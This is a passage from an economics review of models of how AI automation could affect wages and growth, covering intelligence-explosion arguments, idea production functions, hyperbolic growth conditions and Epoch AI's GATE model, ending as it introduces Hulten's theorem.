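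Korinek and Suh also simulate cases in which machines eventually learn to do every human task. If this takes 20 years, wages rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up. If it takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In both cases, under the model's parameters, wages end up 64% below where they started, while output eventually grows by 18% a year. In another simulation, AI quickly automates a large share of tasks but leaves a long tail of hard ones. Wages collapse, then begin to recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up.

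Natural resources make the outlook for wages worse. If 10% of income goes to minerals or other fixed resources, wages peak after about ten years even when the share of human tasks shrinks by only 1% a year.

Trammell and Korinek accept that wages would rise at first but doubt the size of the later fall. Past data can show how much workers add to output when they and machines do different tasks, but not how many machines one worker would be worth if both did the same tasks. Calibrations that fit the past equally well can therefore give very different wages after full automation.

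In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) ties wages to the cost of computation. He assumes that some finite amount of computing power can replicate any kind of work, and that its supply grows without limit. He separates bottleneck work, which must expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. Energy production is probably a bottleneck, while hospitality and the arts may be supplementary. The number of people is fixed, so computers eventually take on every kind of bottleneck work, alone or alongside people. Some supplementary work may stay entirely with people, but only because they are paid too little to be worth replacing.

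No worker can earn more than the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work. If the computing power to replace an hour of a therapist's work rents for $40, nobody will pay a therapist more than $40 for that hour. Without other technical progress, the rental price of computing power settles at a constant level, so wages stop growing while output keeps rising with the number of computers, and labour's share of income approaches zero. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second for a human brain and 10^21 for all the world's computers. Even at the lower figure, eight billion brains have 80,000 times the capacity of those computers. But he also cites an estimate that computers could reach 10^54 operations a second in the long run, which would make the combined capacity of all human brains negligible by comparison.

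Even so, Restrepo argues that workers as a group would earn no less than before AGI. Some of them could move to a zone without AI, produce things in the old way, and earn their old wages. If total wages outside had fallen below that level, moving people into the zone would raise output, and a competitive economy would already have made that gain. Restrepo notes that the argument fails if production also needs something else scarce, such as land, because the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for it.

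The two models reach the same end state. Once machines can do all essential work, a worker earns what machines would earn for doing the same work, output grows with the stock of machines, and labour's share of income vanishes. In both models, the path to that state depends on whether machines or methods are scarce. In Restrepo's model, if computing power is the limit, firms automate gradually and total wages rise throughout. If new algorithms are the limit, wages move in jumps, and automating the last task in a trade always cuts that trade's pay.

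The apparent disagreement between Restrepo and Korinek and Suh about whether wages fall overall comes mostly from their different starting points. Restrepo compares the AGI economy with one in which people work without any computing power, and his model has no other capital. Korinek and Suh's workers start with 4.6 units of capital each, which raises their pay, but automation moves that capital to other tasks. In both models, wages never fall below what people could earn without machines. That floor gives today's workers little protection because their pay depends heavily on the machines they use.

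### The automated share and the elasticity between tasks

Disputes about how much AI will add to growth are largely about two parameters of these models, which tasks machines can do and how well one task can replace another (σ). If σ is a half and machines can do half the tasks, output can't exceed four times what the same people could produce without machines, however many machines there are. If machines can do 90% of the tasks, the limit is 100 times. If σ is one, there is no limit in either case.

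Neither σ nor the automated share is well known. Korinek and Suh assume a σ of 0.5 in their simulations. Acemoglu and Restrepo use 0.8, but that estimate is for capital and labour within an industry, not for tasks. The automated share depends on what AI can do and what it costs, and economists disagree about both. For example, Acemoglu's low estimate of what AI will add over ten years relies on a small automated share.

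## The case that automated AI research compounds

The argument that machines could take over invention goes back to Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make.

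### The gap in Good's argument

Good's conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10% better than itself, the successor manages a 5% improvement, and the next one 2.5%, with each gain half the one before. Every machine designs a better machine, yet none is ever more than about 21% better than the first. An explosion requires that improvements don't get harder too quickly, and Good gave no reason to expect this. Cunningham and colleagues likewise argue that progress could fade even if machines did all the research, because ideas get harder to find or some other input runs short.

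Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, modeled this feedback in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). He assumed that computing power per dollar doubles every four years when the computer science community is its normal size, and that doubling the community would halve that time. Once machines can do computer scientists' work, money spent on machines enlarges the community, and the larger community makes machines cheaper. In his main example, machines equal to the whole community initially cost $100 million, and annual spending on them is $10 million. In the model, the community's size becomes infinite after about 11 years. Ten times the spending shortens this to under five years, and a tenth of the spending lengthens it to over 21.

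These equations have no term for problems getting harder. This is equivalent to setting β to zero in the idea production function, as Romer did five years later, and it guarantees an explosion once machines can join the community. The philosopher Toby Ord, who reviews Solomonoff's model and its successors in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), objects that improving computers has taken ever more labour and capital.

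The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about the missing term in 2008, in blog posts that became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" means an AI improving itself very rapidly. In the comments on one post, *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Hanson pointed out that growth need not accelerate just because several things help each other grow. Yudkowsky agreed, and gave the example of a compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code. A compiler that makes programs run faster can compile its own code and become faster. But it still produces the same translations, so compiling itself again gains nothing.

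They disagreed about how strong such loops are in practice. Yudkowsky doubted that the chip-maker Intel would slow down much if its engineers had to use ten-year-old computers. A former Intel employee replied that chip design time depends closely on the computing power available, though new manufacturing processes also need physical experiments, which faster computers would speed up less. By this stage the dispute was about the percentage by which research speeds up when its tools get 1% better.

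Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, made this the central question. He asked what return an AI gets when it reinvests its intelligence in more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, and he set out three possible answers:

- In a "fizzle", each further gain takes exponentially more work, so reinvestment soon achieves almost nothing.
- In a "combustion", AI gradually speeds up the growth of the whole economy, and no single system contributes more than a small part. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson, who had not confirmed it. It isn't a cautious view, since Hanson expected the world economy to double every year or faster.
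- In an "explosion", one AI improves itself far faster than the economy around it can grow.

Yudkowsky argues for an explosion on the grounds that an AI could use its discoveries to improve the mind that makes the next ones. People have never been able to do this, and agriculture, science and computers all came from brains of roughly the same size and speed. His evidence does not settle the matter. Intel, for example, improved its chips exponentially, but only by spending exponentially more on research.

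The case for a fizzle also depends on how people measure progress. Exponentially more computing power gives a chess program roughly linear gains in its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. But Ord explains that Elo is a logarithm of a more basic quantity, the odds of winning. Measured by those odds, the same progress is exponential. Intelligence in general has no agreed unit, so it is hard to say whether it shows diminishing returns.

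Recent models avoid this problem by measuring algorithmic efficiency instead, which has a natural unit, the amount of computation. Yudkowsky's figures for chess programs illustrate this efficiency. IBM's Deep Blue had a rating of about 2,700 and ran at 11.8 billion operations a second. The later Deep Rybka 3 reached 3,202 at 2.4 billion operations a second, so it played much better chess with a fifth of the computation.

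### When AI does the research

Start from the idea production function, with A as algorithmic efficiency:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

While people do the research, L is the number of researchers, and better algorithms do nothing to increase it. When AI does all of it, L is the number of AI researchers that the available computers can run. That depends on the computing power, C, and on how little of it each AI researcher needs:

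L = C·A

If a laboratory has 1,000 units of computing power and an AI researcher needs ten of them, it can run 100. An algorithm that halves the requirement allows it to run 200 on the same machines. Substituting C·A for L gives

dA/dt = δ (C·A)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

and dividing by A gives the growth rate:

g = δ C^λ A^(λ−β)

Doubling efficiency now doubles the number of AI researchers, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but it also uses up some of the easier ideas, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. If C is fixed, growth speeds up and is hyperbolic when the returns to research, λ/β, exceed one. It is exponential when they equal one and slows down when they are below one.

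Automation has raised the exponent on A from 1−β to 1+λ−β. Cunningham and colleagues call the added channel the "core feedback loop". In this loop, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI produces more research. The loop's strength is the product of the strengths of these two steps. The assumption that L = C·A gives the first step a strength of exactly one, because a 1% gain in efficiency produces 1% more research labour. If the same gain produced only 0.5% more, λ would have to be more than twice β for growth to accelerate.

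The date of the singularity follows from the growth rate. Since g is a constant times A^(λ−β), it grows at the rate (λ−β) times g. Its reciprocal therefore falls in a straight line:

1/g = 1/g0 − (λ−β)t

where g0 is the growth rate at the start and t is the time since then. When 1/g reaches zero, g is infinite. This happens at

t = 1/((λ−β)·g0)

The date comes sooner if initial growth is faster and later if the gap between λ and β is smaller. As the gap approaches zero, the date moves arbitrarily far into the future.

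### Two worked cases

In a hypothetical AI laboratory with a fixed stock of computers, efficiency first doubles in eight months, which is close to the recent pace. Cunningham and colleagues report that between 2019 and 2026 better algorithms made it 700 times faster to train a model to the level of GPT-2, an early language model. That is one doubling about every nine months.

In the first case λ is one and β is 0.5. Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.5, so the next doubling takes 0.71 times as long. The doublings take 8 months, 5.7, 4, 2.8, 2 and so on, and the sum of the whole infinite series is

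8 / (1 − 0.71) ≈ 27 months

The formula gives the same answer. If the first doubling takes eight months, growth starts at 7.3% a month, and 1/(0.5 × 0.073) is about 27 months.

In the second case, λ is still one but β is 1.25. Each doubling takes 1.19 times as long as the last, so successive doublings take 8, 9.5, 11.3, 13.5 and 16 months. Efficiency keeps rising, but its growth rate halves with every four doublings. The table compares both cases with steady exponential growth, which occurs only when β is exactly one.

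| β (λ = 1) | Efficiency after 1 year | After 2 years | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 68 times | 26 months |
| 1 | 2.8 times | 8 times | 80 months |
| 1.25 | 2.7 times | 6 times | 197 months |

After a year, the three laboratories would be hard to tell apart because measurements of algorithmic efficiency are so rough. After two years, the first would be more than ten times as far ahead as the last.

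The second case shows that AI can make research much faster without causing an explosion. With AI researchers, the laboratory's second doubling takes 9.5 months and its third takes 11.3. If it had kept a fixed number of human researchers and made its first doubling in the same eight months, the second would have taken 19 months and the third 45.

If λ exceeds β by only 0.1, the singularity is about ten years away instead of 27 months, and for the first few years growth looks almost exponential.

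### Singularity conditions for a whole economy

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a 2017 working paper that appeared in a book in 2019, Aghion, Jones and Jones ask when automation would cause explosive growth across a whole economy. They distinguish two kinds of explosion. In Type I, the growth rate rises without limit, but output stays finite at every date. In Type II, output becomes infinite at a finite date.

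Type I can occur when machines make all goods, even if AI does no research. Output is then Y = A K, with no diminishing returns to capital. Suppose each unit of capital produces half a unit of output a year and savers invest a fifth of output. Capital then grows by 10% a year, ignoring wear and tear. After technology doubles, capital grows by 20% a year, and after another doubling, by 40%. If technology improves at a steady rate, the economy's growth rate rises exponentially.

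Type II can occur when machines do research, even if making goods still takes people. Suppose the workforce is fixed, output is A K^α L^(1−α), and capital takes the place of researchers in the idea production function. Capital and technology then reinforce each other in two steps:

1. Better technology raises output and therefore investment. Doubling A eventually gives 1/(1−α) doublings of capital, after which diminishing returns stop the accumulation. With α at a third, that is one and a half doublings.
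2. More capital means more research. Each doubling of capital eventually gives λ/β doublings of technology.

If a doubling of technology leads, by way of capital, to more than one further doubling, the process explodes. The condition is

(λ/β) × 1/(1−α) > 1

If α is one third, λ/β only needs to exceed two thirds. This is less than the software model requires, because here the stock of machines doing research can grow. Research doesn't have to be fully automated. If capital's exponent in research is only half of λ because people still do part of the work, λ/β must exceed four thirds, which might be true in some fields.

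The estimates of β that Jones reports fall on both sides of the threshold. With λ at one, the left side of the condition is 6 for semiconductors and 0.5 for the whole economy, so an economy in which all ideas were as hard to find as the average would not reach a singularity even with fully automated research. The partial-automation result also requires σ, the elasticity of substitution between people and machines in research, to be at least one.

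### The software-only argument

Tom Davidson, who wrote the 2021 report on explosive growth, built a more detailed model of AI progress in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). The model tracks computing power, algorithms and spending as the share of cognitive work AI can do rises from 20% to 100%. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson asked whether progress could accelerate through software alone, without more chips.

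They had a practical reason for leaving hardware out. A new chip factory takes years to build, whereas a laboratory can install better software on the computers it already has. Yudkowsky had drawn a similar distinction with the example of the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. On average, each neutron led to 1.0006 new ones, but a small fraction of them arrived late, so the reaction doubled only every two minutes. Had the prompt neutrons alone reached that figure, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. In the same way, an AI that can reinvest its gains at once may grow much faster than one that has to wait for factories, even if the return on each round is equal. (The comparison has a limit. A constant return of this kind gives only exponential growth, however fast.)

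The first reason to expect strong returns is that AI researchers are cheap to copy. Solomonoff observed in 1985 that training an intelligent machine may cost a great deal, but training the next costs very little because its memory can come from the first. The computers that trained an AI can also run many copies of it. Suppose training takes 10^27 operations over 100 days, or about 10^20 a second. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second for the human brain. If an AI researcher needs as much computation as a brain, the same computers could run about 120 to 12,000 AI researchers day and night.

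Efficiency gains can also make each researcher faster. A hundred researchers who start on the same day may duplicate each other's work, which is why λ is usually below one for people. One researcher who works a hundred times as fast can learn from each result before choosing the next experiment. Solomonoff thought a single large machine would have a similar advantage over a group of scientists, who can share only what they can put into words. He expected its scientific output to rise by a larger percentage than its computing power, which would put λ above one. He gave no data for this, and some research cannot speed up this way because its experiments take a long time however quickly the researcher thinks.

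AI research can compound because its discoveries can make AI researchers cheaper to run. When somebody finds an algorithm that needs half the computation, every copy can use it, and the research workforce doubles without recruiting or training people. Better algorithms can also make the researchers more intelligent, which the model leaves out. Ord therefore describes the model as something of a lower bound, since at each stage an AI could choose to work on greater intelligence whenever that would help more than greater efficiency.

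None of this would matter much if problems got harder faster than the workforce grew. Eth and Davidson accept that problems do get harder. Cunningham and colleagues cite their paper among those whose estimates imply that software progress would slow down if only the existing stock of ideas fed back into research. But Eth and Davidson argue from the historical record that the additional labour more than makes up for this. Efficiency has risen 700-fold since 2019, which is nine and a half doublings. If research effort rose less than 700-fold over the same years, then each doubling of effort brought more than one doubling of efficiency, and λ/β was above one.

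The calculation depends on what counts as research effort. The number of AI researchers has grown much more slowly than the computing power they use for experiments. If that computing power caused most of the progress, the calculation overstates the researchers' contribution, and adding AI researchers to a fixed stock of computers would achieve less than the equation predicts. The 700-fold figure is also for one modest level of capability, and progress at the frontier may differ. Cunningham and colleagues conclude from present data that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

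### The limits that proponents accept

Ord is not sure anyone in the field believes a real quantity will reach infinity. Solomonoff, whose own equations produced an infinity, gave the usual reason, which is that such results normally mean the equations stop being valid as the predicted date approaches. He thought it very likely that the scientific community's effective size would grow at least a hundredfold before the equations failed.

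The claim is therefore that growth rises for a period between the start of automation and some limit. In the first worked case, if algorithms can improve at most a hundredfold, the laboratory reaches that limit in a little under 25 months, compared with 53 months at a steady doubling every eight months. If the limit is a thousandfold, it takes 26 months instead of 80. Raising the limit tenfold adds less than two months because the last doublings are very quick. The outcome therefore depends far more on the level at which progress stops than on the date of the singularity.

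That level is unknown. Ord lists several possible ceilings, including the best performance that neural networks can reach on given computers, the physical limits of silicon chips, and the lack of training data for skills that people rarely write down. Progress could also stall earlier because of a weakness in the AI that starts the process. Other limits apply to the rate of improvement. In the first case the tenth doubling would take 11 days, and a laboratory might need longer than that just to train its next model. Eth and Davidson consider AI systems that shorten their own training, but they don't suggest this could continue indefinitely.

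Greater efficiency also does not guarantee that AI will improve at every task. The equation L = C·A describes a growing workforce of AI researchers of a given quality, so Ord calls the result a labour explosion. Much recent progress has come from training AI on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and programming. More computation may add little on tasks whose answers are harder to check, so a laboratory could make its algorithms thousands of times more efficient and still have systems worse than people at some kinds of work.

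Ord also points out that AI could transform research without this kind of acceleration. If AI made research ten times as fast and growth then stayed steady, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress at the old pace.

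## How hardware, investment and wider automation strengthen the loop

The software-only argument keeps the stock of computers fixed. But AI that can improve software could also design better chips, and if it made the whole economy richer, investors would have more money to buy chips. Davidson and colleagues, in NBER working paper 35155, add both effects and calculate how much automation would then make growth hyperbolic. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, argues in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that growth could instead accelerate mainly through AI doing ordinary work, with automated research playing a minor part.

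### How progress in one field feeds another

With one technology and a fixed number of human researchers, growth slows down whenever β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, is above zero. With two technologies, such as software and chips, progress in each can speed up research in the other. Better chips let software researchers run larger experiments, and better software helps engineers design chips. Suppose a 1% improvement in either field makes research in the other 0.5% more productive. The eventual gain depends on β in the field that benefits. If β is 1 in software, the 0.5% boost to research eventually makes software 0.5% better. If β is 0.2 in chips, the same boost makes chips 2.5% better before harder problems cancel it out. So a 1% improvement in chips makes software 0.5% better, which then makes chips a further 1.25% better. The gain is larger after each trip round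 the loop, so growth is hyperbolic even though each field would slow down on its own.

Investment can also create a feedback loop, because better technology raises output and part of the extra output pays for research. But if only people can do research and their number is fixed, a bigger research budget mostly raises their pay. Automation lets the money buy more research, because a laboratory can rent chips and run AI researchers on them. In any sector where AI does some of the work, better software, better chips and higher output all add to the workforce.

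With many technologies, it isn't practical to check the loops one at a time, so the paper's general condition uses the largest eigenvalue of a matrix. The matrix has a row and a column for every technology, and each entry is the percentage by which one technology eventually improves when another improves by 1%. Multiplying a set of improvements by the matrix gives the improvements they lead to, and multiplying again gives the next round. Over many rounds, the improvements grow or shrink by a constant average factor per round, which is the largest eigenvalue. Growth is hyperbolic if this factor is above one, but if it is below one, each round adds less than the one before and the acceleration dies out. A field where ideas run out quickly can still keep growing if advances in other fields help it enough.

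### The condition for hyperbolic growth

For an economy with AI workers, the condition reduces to a single sum. The number of AI workers depends on the software's efficiency, the computation each dollar of chips provides, and total spending on chips. If chip spending is a fixed fraction of output, anything that raises output also raises the number of AI workers.

Let f be the automated share in each sector, with a subscript Y for producing goods and services, S for software research, H for hardware research and A for all other research. Each kind of research has its own β, and λ is one throughout. Capital's exponent is α, so labour's share of output is 1−α. Now increase the number of AI workers by 1% and follow the effects:

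- In production, labour input rises by fY per cent. Once investment has caught up, output and chip spending are also fY per cent higher.
- In software research, effort rises by fS per cent, which eventually makes software fS/βS per cent more efficient.
- In hardware research, the same reasoning gives chips that are fH/βH per cent better.
- In other research, general technology improves by fA/βA per cent. Better technology also leads to more investment in machines, which multiplies the effect on output by 1/(1−α).

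Adding these up gives the percentage by which the number of AI workers rises again. Growth is hyperbolic if

fY + fS/βS + fH/βH + fA/((1−α)βA) > 1

Davidson and colleagues set βS at one, βH at 0.2 and βA at 3.1, with a labour share of 0.6. (The β values come from the historical record of research effort and progress.) Full automation of production then contributes 1 to the sum, software research 1, hardware research 5, and other research 1/(0.6 × 3.1), or 0.54. The thresholds follow by division:

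| Where AI does part of the work | Sum at full automation | Share AI must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| All sectors equally | 7.54 | 13% |
| Software and hardware research | 6 | 17% |
| Hardware research only | 5 | 20% |
| Software research only | 1 | 100% |
| Other research only | 0.54 | Never enough |

Software research alone is exactly at the threshold for explosive growth. Automating it completely would produce only exponential growth, but the slightest help from another sector would make growth explosive.

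Hardware matters most because chips have improved so much for each increase in research effort. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a shorter column for general readers by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, says that automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods. Under the condition above, it contributes five times as much as automating a task in production and nine times as much as automating one in other research, so the column may mean research that improves final goods.

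Automation can raise growth considerably before it reaches the threshold. Davidson and colleagues report that automating 8% of tasks would double the economy's steady growth rate. The effect grows faster than the share of work automated because each round of the loop adds to the last. If AI does 4% of the work in every sector, the sum is 0.3, and an initial 1% increase in AI workers eventually becomes 1.4%. At 8% automation it becomes 2.5%, and at 12% about 10%.

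### The simulation and its assumptions

The best-known result in the paper is for an economy with full automation of software research and 5% automation everywhere else. Software contributes 1 to the sum and the other sectors contribute 0.33, for a total of 1.33. In Davidson and colleagues' simulation, which is calibrated to trends in AI progress, this economy reaches a singularity within six years. Three quarters of the extra 0.33 comes from hardware research, so even this software-led scenario depends on AI doing a little of the chip design.

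The six-year estimate counts from when AI can already do all software research, and doesn't include the time it takes to get there. The thresholds don't give dates either. The authors note that an economy only just above the threshold may take many decades to reach the singularity. They call the six-year figure an illustrative, back-of-the-envelope calibration, and they list physical limits on building computers among the things that could change the outcome.

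The paper's most important assumption is that σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is one. Suppose AI does 13% of tasks and the number of AI workers rises a millionfold, while people do the other 87% as before. With σ at one, the combined labour input becomes six times as large. With σ at a half, it can't rise by more than 15%, because the work people still do limits the total. Under the paper's assumption, a small automated share remains a constant exponent however far AI workers outnumber people, which is why a threshold as low as 13% is possible. The authors accept that bottlenecks are important, but in another version of the model they find that fast enough automation of new tasks can offset them.

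The condition also treats each β as constant. If chip research is about to get much harder, a β of 0.2 based on past research will overstate the largest term in the sum.

### When machines do all the work

The same condition also covers the alternative case in which AI does all the work in production and none of the research. The sum is then exactly one, and growth is exponential even without new ideas.

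Trammell and Korinek regard this as the more reliable way for AI to transform growth. Output is then proportional to capital, as in Aghion, Jones and Jones's case of fully automated production, but growth need not reach 30% a year. If machines produce output worth half their own value each year and 5% of them wear out, an economy that invests 30% of its output grows by 10% a year. To grow by 30%, it would need to invest 70% of its output or have more productive machines.

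Trammell and Korinek show that if machines improve steadily, growth would normally still accelerate even if people saved less as they got richer. Better machines raise the return on saving, and under standard assumptions about preferences, the saving rate can't fall fast enough to cancel the effect of better machines. That could happen only if people became less and less willing to put off consumption as they got richer.

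Steady technological progress speeds up growth only slowly. If technology improves by 2% a year, the growth rate takes about 35 years to double. Automating research has a much larger effect. The number of machines grows by some percentage each year, so research effort does too, and technology keeps improving even as problems get harder. Better technology makes the number of machines grow faster, which in turn makes research effort grow faster. Growth is therefore hyperbolic for any β, although a large β delays it.

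For example, suppose β is 3.1 and machines don't wear out. If the stock of machines starts by growing 10% a year and technology 2.4%, growth in machines reaches 20% a year after about 20 years and 37% after 30, and the singularity comes after 41. A fully automated economy could therefore take decades to reach growth rates that the economy in the six-year simulation passes almost immediately.

Natural resources also slow growth. Robin Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) was an early model of an economy in which machines can do all human work, and Trammell and Korinek follow its treatment of land, which stands for any input that people can't make more of. If σ between land and all other inputs is one, land receives a constant share of income. If that share is 5%, returns to capital diminish again, but only weakly. Output then grows at 20 times the rate of technological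 progress, compared with 1.5 times when capital's share is a third. If technology improves by 1.3% a year, annual growth rises from about 2% to 26%.

A land share of 5% is cautious, since natural resources actually receive a smaller share of income, with no clear upward trend. Trammell and Korinek also note that people use energy at less than a five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth. In the long run, resources may be harder to replace than this version assumes, in which case their share of income would rise as machines multiplied. Even then, if both production and research were automated, growth would keep accelerating for some time. With λ at one and β at 3.1, it would start to slow only when resources took about 32% of income.

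In their review, Trammell and Korinek find that automating research alone has a much weaker effect. They use an economy-wide estimate of one third for λ/β, and at this value automated research can't sustain even exponential growth unless the population grows. If the population grows by 1% a year, automating research raises long-run technological progress from 0.33% a year to 0.5%. They accept that software and chips may be exceptions, because returns to research have been higher there.

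There could also be a large temporary surge. By one estimate, if AI matched the efficiency of the human brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The total capacity of these chips has been doubling about every ten months. Even a temporary surge could have permanent effects if the virtual researchers worked out how to automate production.

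### Increasing returns from copying workers

In the simplest version of the model, full automation gives exponential growth because doubling the machines doubles output. Doubling an AI workforce might more than double output. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu made the general case for such increasing returns in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), and a later essay by Epoch AI adds a source of increasing returns that human workers don't have. A trained AI model is non-rival, like the design of Romer's disk drive, so every copy benefits when a company spends more on training.

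Suppose a company uses 10^26 operations to train a model and another 10^26 to run it. If it doubles the computation for running the model, it can run twice as many copies and get twice the output. If it also doubles the computation for training, the new model needs less computation per task. Epoch AI's estimates suggest, with a lot of uncertainty, that a tenfold increase in training computation can replace roughly a tenfold increase in running computation. At that rate, doubling both gives four times the output.

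The essay then describes a toy economy in which AI makes computer chips, and half the chips are used to train AI and half to run it. If the stock of chips starts at one and initially grows at 50% a year, the first doubling takes 1.05 years. The next three take 0.65, 0.43 and 0.30 years, and the stock becomes infinite after 3.14 years. AI does no research in the ordinary sense in this model, but the extra chips it makes are also used to train better models.

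This economy has no worn-out chips, falling prices or material shortages. Epoch AI also accepts that training and running computation can usually be traded for each other over only a few powers of ten, and that each task needs some minimum amount of computation. The increasing returns would therefore last for a limited number of doublings, but they are still a reason to think that a fully automated economy would grow faster than one with ordinary machines.

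### Why research might matter less than ordinary work

Epoch AI concedes that a technology used only to automate research would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth, but it argues that automating ordinary work would add more. It cites US growth accounting for 1988 to 2022, when output per hour grew by about 1.9% a year. Total factor productivity (TFP) accounted for 0.8 points of that. In official statistics, research by private firms accounts for about 0.2 points, and Epoch AI adds a similar amount for public research. Research therefore explains about a fifth of the growth in output per hour, while more capital per worker explains about half.

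This accounting probably understates the role of research. In Solow's model, capital per worker can keep rising only if technology keeps improving, so much of the growth attributed to machines ultimately depends on new ideas. In Epoch AI's figures, research accounts for half of TFP growth, so by Solow's reasoning it would account for about half of all lasting growth.

The essay also compares the effects of adding 1% to each of the economy's inputs. An extra 1% of labour raises output by about 0.6%, around five times the effect of an extra 1% of research. Even if research caused all TFP growth, its effect would be only half that of labour. But the United States spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour, so 1% of all labour is far more work than 1% of research labour. On these figures, each additional AI worker would eventually add several times more to output in research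 than in an ordinary job.

Epoch AI argues that most of the benefit of research goes to people other than the firm that pays for it, so an AI company may earn more by selling ordinary work even if research would do more for the economy. Trammell and Korinek note that an inventor profits from an invention only until somebody improves on it. If AI shortens that period, investors may pay for less research, and in one model partial automation of research lowers growth.

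### GATE

*GATE* (2025), also from Epoch AI, is a model of the broad-automation route that anyone can run online with their own assumptions. Its three parts turn investment into AI, AI into automated work, and automated work into output, part of which is reinvested in AI.

In the first part, the economy spends money on chips, hardware research and software research. The two kinds of research follow equations like the idea production function, with research spending in place of the number of researchers. Better software makes all existing computers more useful, while better hardware helps only the computers that the economy buys afterwards. *GATE* also includes several obstacles to growth in computing power:

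- Building up computing capacity faster costs disproportionately more, because chip factories and their suppliers take time to expand.
- About 30% of the stock of computers wears out or becomes obsolete each year.
- Hardware and software efficiency get harder to improve as they approach a maximum, which the user can set.
- Waste heat limits total computation to 2 × 10^38 operations a year, a figure based on 1% of the solar energy the Earth receives.

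The second part links computation to the share of tasks that AI can do. Below a certain amount of training, AI does no more tasks than it does today. Above that, each tenfold increase in training adds the same number of percentage points until AI can do everything. If AI did 10% of tasks at the start and full automation needed a millionfold increase in training, each tenfold increase would add 15 points. The economy must also divide its computers between training better models, which can do more tasks, and running "digital workers" on the tasks that AI can already do. Running a model for longer can partly make up for less training. In one of the paper's examples, a model trained with 10^30 operations can do the tasks of one trained with 10^31 if it uses up to 100 times the computation when it runs.

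In the last part, people and digital workers do the tasks, and their combined work, capital and a fixed resource such as land produce output. Unlike the model of Davidson and colleagues, *GATE* sets σ between tasks below one, so tasks that only people can do hold output back, though less so as AI takes over more of them. Users can assume either that displaced workers move freely to the remaining tasks or that they never find other work. The second assumption makes the shortage of human labour as severe as possible. In either case, output becomes close to proportional to capital as automation approaches completion.

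In the model, a single planner makes all investment decisions to maximize the value of households' consumption over time. The planner considers every benefit of research, while a private firm considers only its own profit, so the projections could be substantially too high, according to the paper. One optional setting lowers the return the planner expects from research. Another makes the planner unsure whether AI will ever be able to do all tasks, which makes investment more cautious.

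For each set of assumptions, *GATE* produces year-by-year paths for world output and its growth rate, consumption, investment, the size of the largest training run and the share of tasks automated. It also tracks hardware and software efficiency, and how computation is split between training and running AI. Users can compare scenarios, for instance to see whether slower chip construction or a later date for full automation delays growth more.

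In *GATE*, TFP is constant and AI does no general research, so any acceleration comes from the growing supply of digital workers. The model shows that broad automation can be enough to accelerate growth, but it cannot support Epoch AI's stronger claim that broad automation matters more than research, because it leaves most research out.

### Where the acceleration would start

Both groups expect growth to accelerate if AI does enough of the work, but they disagree about how this will begin. One group expects it to begin inside AI laboratories, with the automated share in software research approaching 100% while the other shares in the condition above are still small. The other group expects it to begin only after companies have put AI to work across the economy, with production automated first and research late.

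Epoch AI bases its view on what research jobs involve. It reviewed 14 tasks that an official American survey lists for medical scientists, such as handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples, and judged that only six could be done with abstract reasoning alone. Only one of those six was among the five most important tasks. Epoch AI argues that AI able to do all 14 could already do most other jobs. This argument is persuasive for laboratory science but much less so for software research, which is done almost entirely on computers. Trammell and Korinek cite contrary evidence from a study in which scientists and researchers were the most exposed to language models of 11 groups of occupations. But exposure means only that AI could help with the work, which is far from fully automating it.

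Another disagreement is about what research needs besides researchers. Epoch AI has estimated that a software-only singularity would be about as likely as not if researchers' effort were the only input. But it considers one unlikely because software research also needs computing power for experiments, and increasing that requires building chips. Trammell and Korinek raise the possibility that data is a similar constraint. AI may need to learn from what people and firms do at work, and the supply of this information grows with the economy, however many virtual researchers a laboratory can run.

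The two routes would look very different in advance. If Epoch AI is right, several waves of automation will displace large numbers of workers before growth takes off, and this will be obvious even without economic statistics. Trammell and Korinek point out that if the acceleration starts in the laboratories, output and wages may look almost normal until shortly before it reaches the rest of the economy.

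## The case that AI adds little to growth in ten years

In all these models, growth takes off only if AI does a large share of some kind of work. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, expects that within ten years firms will find it profitable to automate less than 5% of tasks. He uses the kind of task model he developed with Restrepo, and calculates that AI will raise US TFP by at most 0.66% over the decade, or about 0.07% a year.

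### Hulten's theorem

The calculation relies on a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. When an activity gets slightly cheaper, TFP in the whole economy rises by the percentage saved multiplied by the activity's share of output. If bookkeeping costs 2% of GDP and new software makes it 10% cheaper, TFP rises by 0.2%.

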